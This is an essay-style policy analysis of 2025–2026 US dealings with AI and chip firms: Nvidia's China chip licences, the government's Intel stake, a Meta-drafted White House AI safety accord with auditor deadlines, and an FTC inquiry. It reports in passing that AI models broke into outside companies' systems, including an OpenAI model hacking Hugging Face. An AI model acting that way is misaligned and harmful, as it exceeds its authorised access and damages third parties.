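Huang kept asking for permission to sell better chips. In November 2025 Trump said he would keep Nvidia's most advanced line, Blackwell, for the United States. On 8 December, less than a week after meeting Huang again, he announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, the best chip of the generation before Blackwell. By the Commerce Department's measure, the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20. The government's share would rise to 25 percent.

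The Commerce Department turned the announcement into a rule in January 2026. Officials review each application separately. Nvidia must show that American customers won't wait longer for their orders, and it can send China no more than half as many H200s as it ships to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and buyers must prevent military use. The rule kept the ban on Blackwell and the newer Rubin chips.

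The government used a tariff to collect the money. Taiwan makes the H200, and chips bound for China must first enter the United States for testing. The day after the department announced the rule, Trump put a 25 percent tariff on such chips as they enter, exempting those that stay in American data centres. The Constitution's ban on export taxes doesn't cover imports.

China was again reluctant to allow imports. Customs officers were reportedly told in January not to let the H200 in, but later that month the government approved some purchases by large technology companies. In late February Nvidia told investors that it had licences for small amounts, had earned nothing from them yet, and did not know whether China would allow the imports.

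Nvidia twice won the rule it wanted, which few companies in this history have managed even once. In exchange, it accepted a charge that Congress never voted for, which gives future presidents a precedent for charging a company for permission. Nvidia also lost $4.5 billion in April 2025, far more than it has reported earning from the licences.

It is less clear that Nvidia won by cooperating. Most of Huang's effort was ordinary lobbying, though the revenue share and his pledges to build AI equipment in the United States were real concessions. The change in the government's decision also served Nvidia's commercial interest. Huang and some officials believe that the sales to China also help the United States, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly compared them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Neither company is a neutral judge, since Nvidia gains from Chinese customers and Anthropic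 would gain from weaker Chinese competitors.

### Intel

Intel, the American chipmaker, did worse from a similar series of meetings. In 2024 the Biden administration awarded it up to $7.86 billion in grants for new factories under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to bring chipmaking back to the United States. By August 2025 the company had received $2.2 billion and was already building the factories.

On 7 August Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past investments in Chinese companies. Tan met Trump at the White House four days later. On 22 August Intel announced that the government would take a stake of just under 10 percent for $8.9 billion. Of that, $5.7 billion came from grants that Intel had been promised but had not yet received, and $3.2 billion came from a separate award for making military chips.

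The government paid $20.47 a share for its stake in Intel when the market price was $24.80. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. The deal also removed conditions that let the government reclaim grants or share in Intel's profits, and Lip-Bu Tan kept his job as chief executive. Trump said afterwards that Tan had come in wanting to keep his job and had ended up giving the country $10 billion.

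This is close to a textbook hold-up. Intel had started its factories relying on one administration's promise, and the next administration renegotiated before paying the rest. Intel did benefit from the exchange, because money in hand was worth more than a promise that depended on a president who disliked the law behind it. Its share price also rose well above what the government paid by the end of the year, helped by a $5 billion investment from Nvidia. But no one has shown that having the government as a shareholder gave Intel a say in chip policy.

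### An accord written by Meta

By September 2026, AI models had broken into outside companies' systems, and several executives were calling for slower development. On 29 September, Trump had lunch at the White House with the heads of the largest AI companies. That evening he published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI.

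Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the pledge. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that the idea came from a conversation at the previous week's state dinner for Xi Jinping. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at the dinner. He then spoke to Huang, circulated a draft before the lunch, and relied on Huang to gather support. Politico confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom said that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment.

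The companies promised to set up "robust internal controls" over their models, hire an independent auditor to assess them, and create a board committee to read the auditor's reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The controls should track what a model can do and stop it from hacking into other systems. Some of the companies were already taking similar steps or had promised to.

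The accord was one page long, with no deadlines and no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". He had promised earlier that day never to stifle the technology's growth, so the companies can't claim that signing got them that promise. They did get a president's signature on a text one of them had written and, at least for the time being, support in Congress. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a stopgap while legislation is stuck, and reports that Johnson told journalists that proposals from an earlier House task force were now obsolete.

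Trump also said that the executives had agreed to calm local opposition to data centres by giving more money to schools or helping to lower energy costs. This would be a concession if the companies kept to it, but he gave no amounts.

Zuckerberg's draft is a literal case of influence, because the government adopted an agreement that would not have existed in that form without him. It is hard to say what the government would have done otherwise, but Trump opposed regulation and Congress was divided, so the most likely alternative was probably no action. If so, the accord slightly increased the pressure on the companies. A critic could reply that public alarm was growing and that the accord gave politicians a reason to wait.

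Amodei also signed the accord, though he had been calling for a slowdown and it doesn't include one. He told reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to deal with them was still under discussion.

### Deadlines in December

On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. The White House then published dates, which are set out in Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

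| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Make public a plan, with dates, for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

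The deadlines make the accord firmer than it was in September, but they are still voluntary, and the auditors have no set date by which to finish. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, so an auditor hired in December may have to judge a company against standards that the company won't finish until the end of January.

After the 2023 commitments, Wang and colleagues recommended that future ones be precise, suited to each kind of company, and open to public checking. The December dates make the accord more precise. But it is poorly suited to different kinds of company, since Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, signed the same text as the companies that build the leading models. It also does little for public checking, because the auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's own board and the published terms don't require anyone to release them.

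The accord's published terms include no penalty for leaving, but the companies that signed still have reason to be careful. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed Biden's commitments in 2023, but neither signed the accord, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch. Neither company is known to have suffered for not signing. A company that signed and then withdrew would attract more attention than one that never signed, and it would be defying an administration that had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk over a contract clause. Emil Michael, who handled that dispute for the Pentagon, is a vice chair of the task force.

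### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American consumer protection law. In mid-October 2026, about two weeks after the lunch, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

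The FTC's inquiry had begun in the summer, so the accord did not prompt it. Signing the accord did not end the inquiry, and the FTC's demands increased afterwards. OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms and Anthropic had refused them, but the FTC subpoenaed both, so any goodwill OpenAI earned from the Pentagon did not protect it from the inquiry.

This is fairly good evidence that cooperating with one part of a government doesn't protect a company from another. It is weaker evidence about cooperation in general, because the safety incidents gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) an ordinary reason to ask questions, and nobody can tell whether it would have been harsher towards a company that had refused to sign. Trump may not have expected the FTC to have a role. Duball noticed that Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with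 misuse of AI, but not the FTC. Yet Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made FTC chairman in 2025, is one of the task force's vice chairs.

The companies also face private lawsuits that no agreement with the president can stop. A class action in California accuses OpenAI of breaking a state computer crime law when one of its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A Secretary of Defense promised the telegraph companies that the government wouldn't prosecute them, but the published terms of the accord give the AI companies no immunity.

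### Writing their own rules

Critics of the accord say it lets companies set the standards they will be judged by. Three months earlier, *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Cofone, 2026) had made the broader point that AI providers, rather than regulators, increasingly write the standards for judging AI systems. Outside auditors don't solve this, because they can report whether a company followed its own procedures but can't strengthen weak ones, and the company chooses and pays them.

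The accord also resembles what Stigler described, in that an industry is shaping the rules that govern it. But Stigler's companies wanted the state to keep competitors out, and the accord gives the state no power to do that. If Congress later made the companies' internal standards law, smaller competitors might find them expensive to meet, and the accord would fit Stigler's description more closely.

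Other critics accept voluntary rules as a start but worry that they will become permanent. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* warns of "a decade of voluntary commitments" with no enforceable accountability. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. The history since 2023 supports their worry. The 2023 promises were supposed to last until regulation replaced them, but more than three years later the federal government has asked for another set.

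Defenders reply that the technology changes too fast for legislators, and that the companies' own engineers know best how to control it. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted the wisdom of putting so much faith in self-policing so soon after the hacking incidents. Engineers' knowledge is a good reason to let companies propose controls, but it doesn't explain why the companies should also decide whether those controls are good enough.

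Voluntary standards can acquire force later. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* observes that regulators and courts often use them as reference points. The organisation runs self-regulation schemes, so it has an interest in the claim, but the FTC can treat a company's broken public promise as deception, and it has brought many such cases over privacy policies. If a company announced safety controls in December and ignored them in March, the commission or a customer's lawyer could cite the specific promise it broke. The accord itself acknowledges that it "may make sense to codify these steps".

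That route works only if the promises are public and precise and an agency is willing to enforce them. The six companies have agreed to announce plans by 31 December, and those plans will show how much they are prepared to put in writing.
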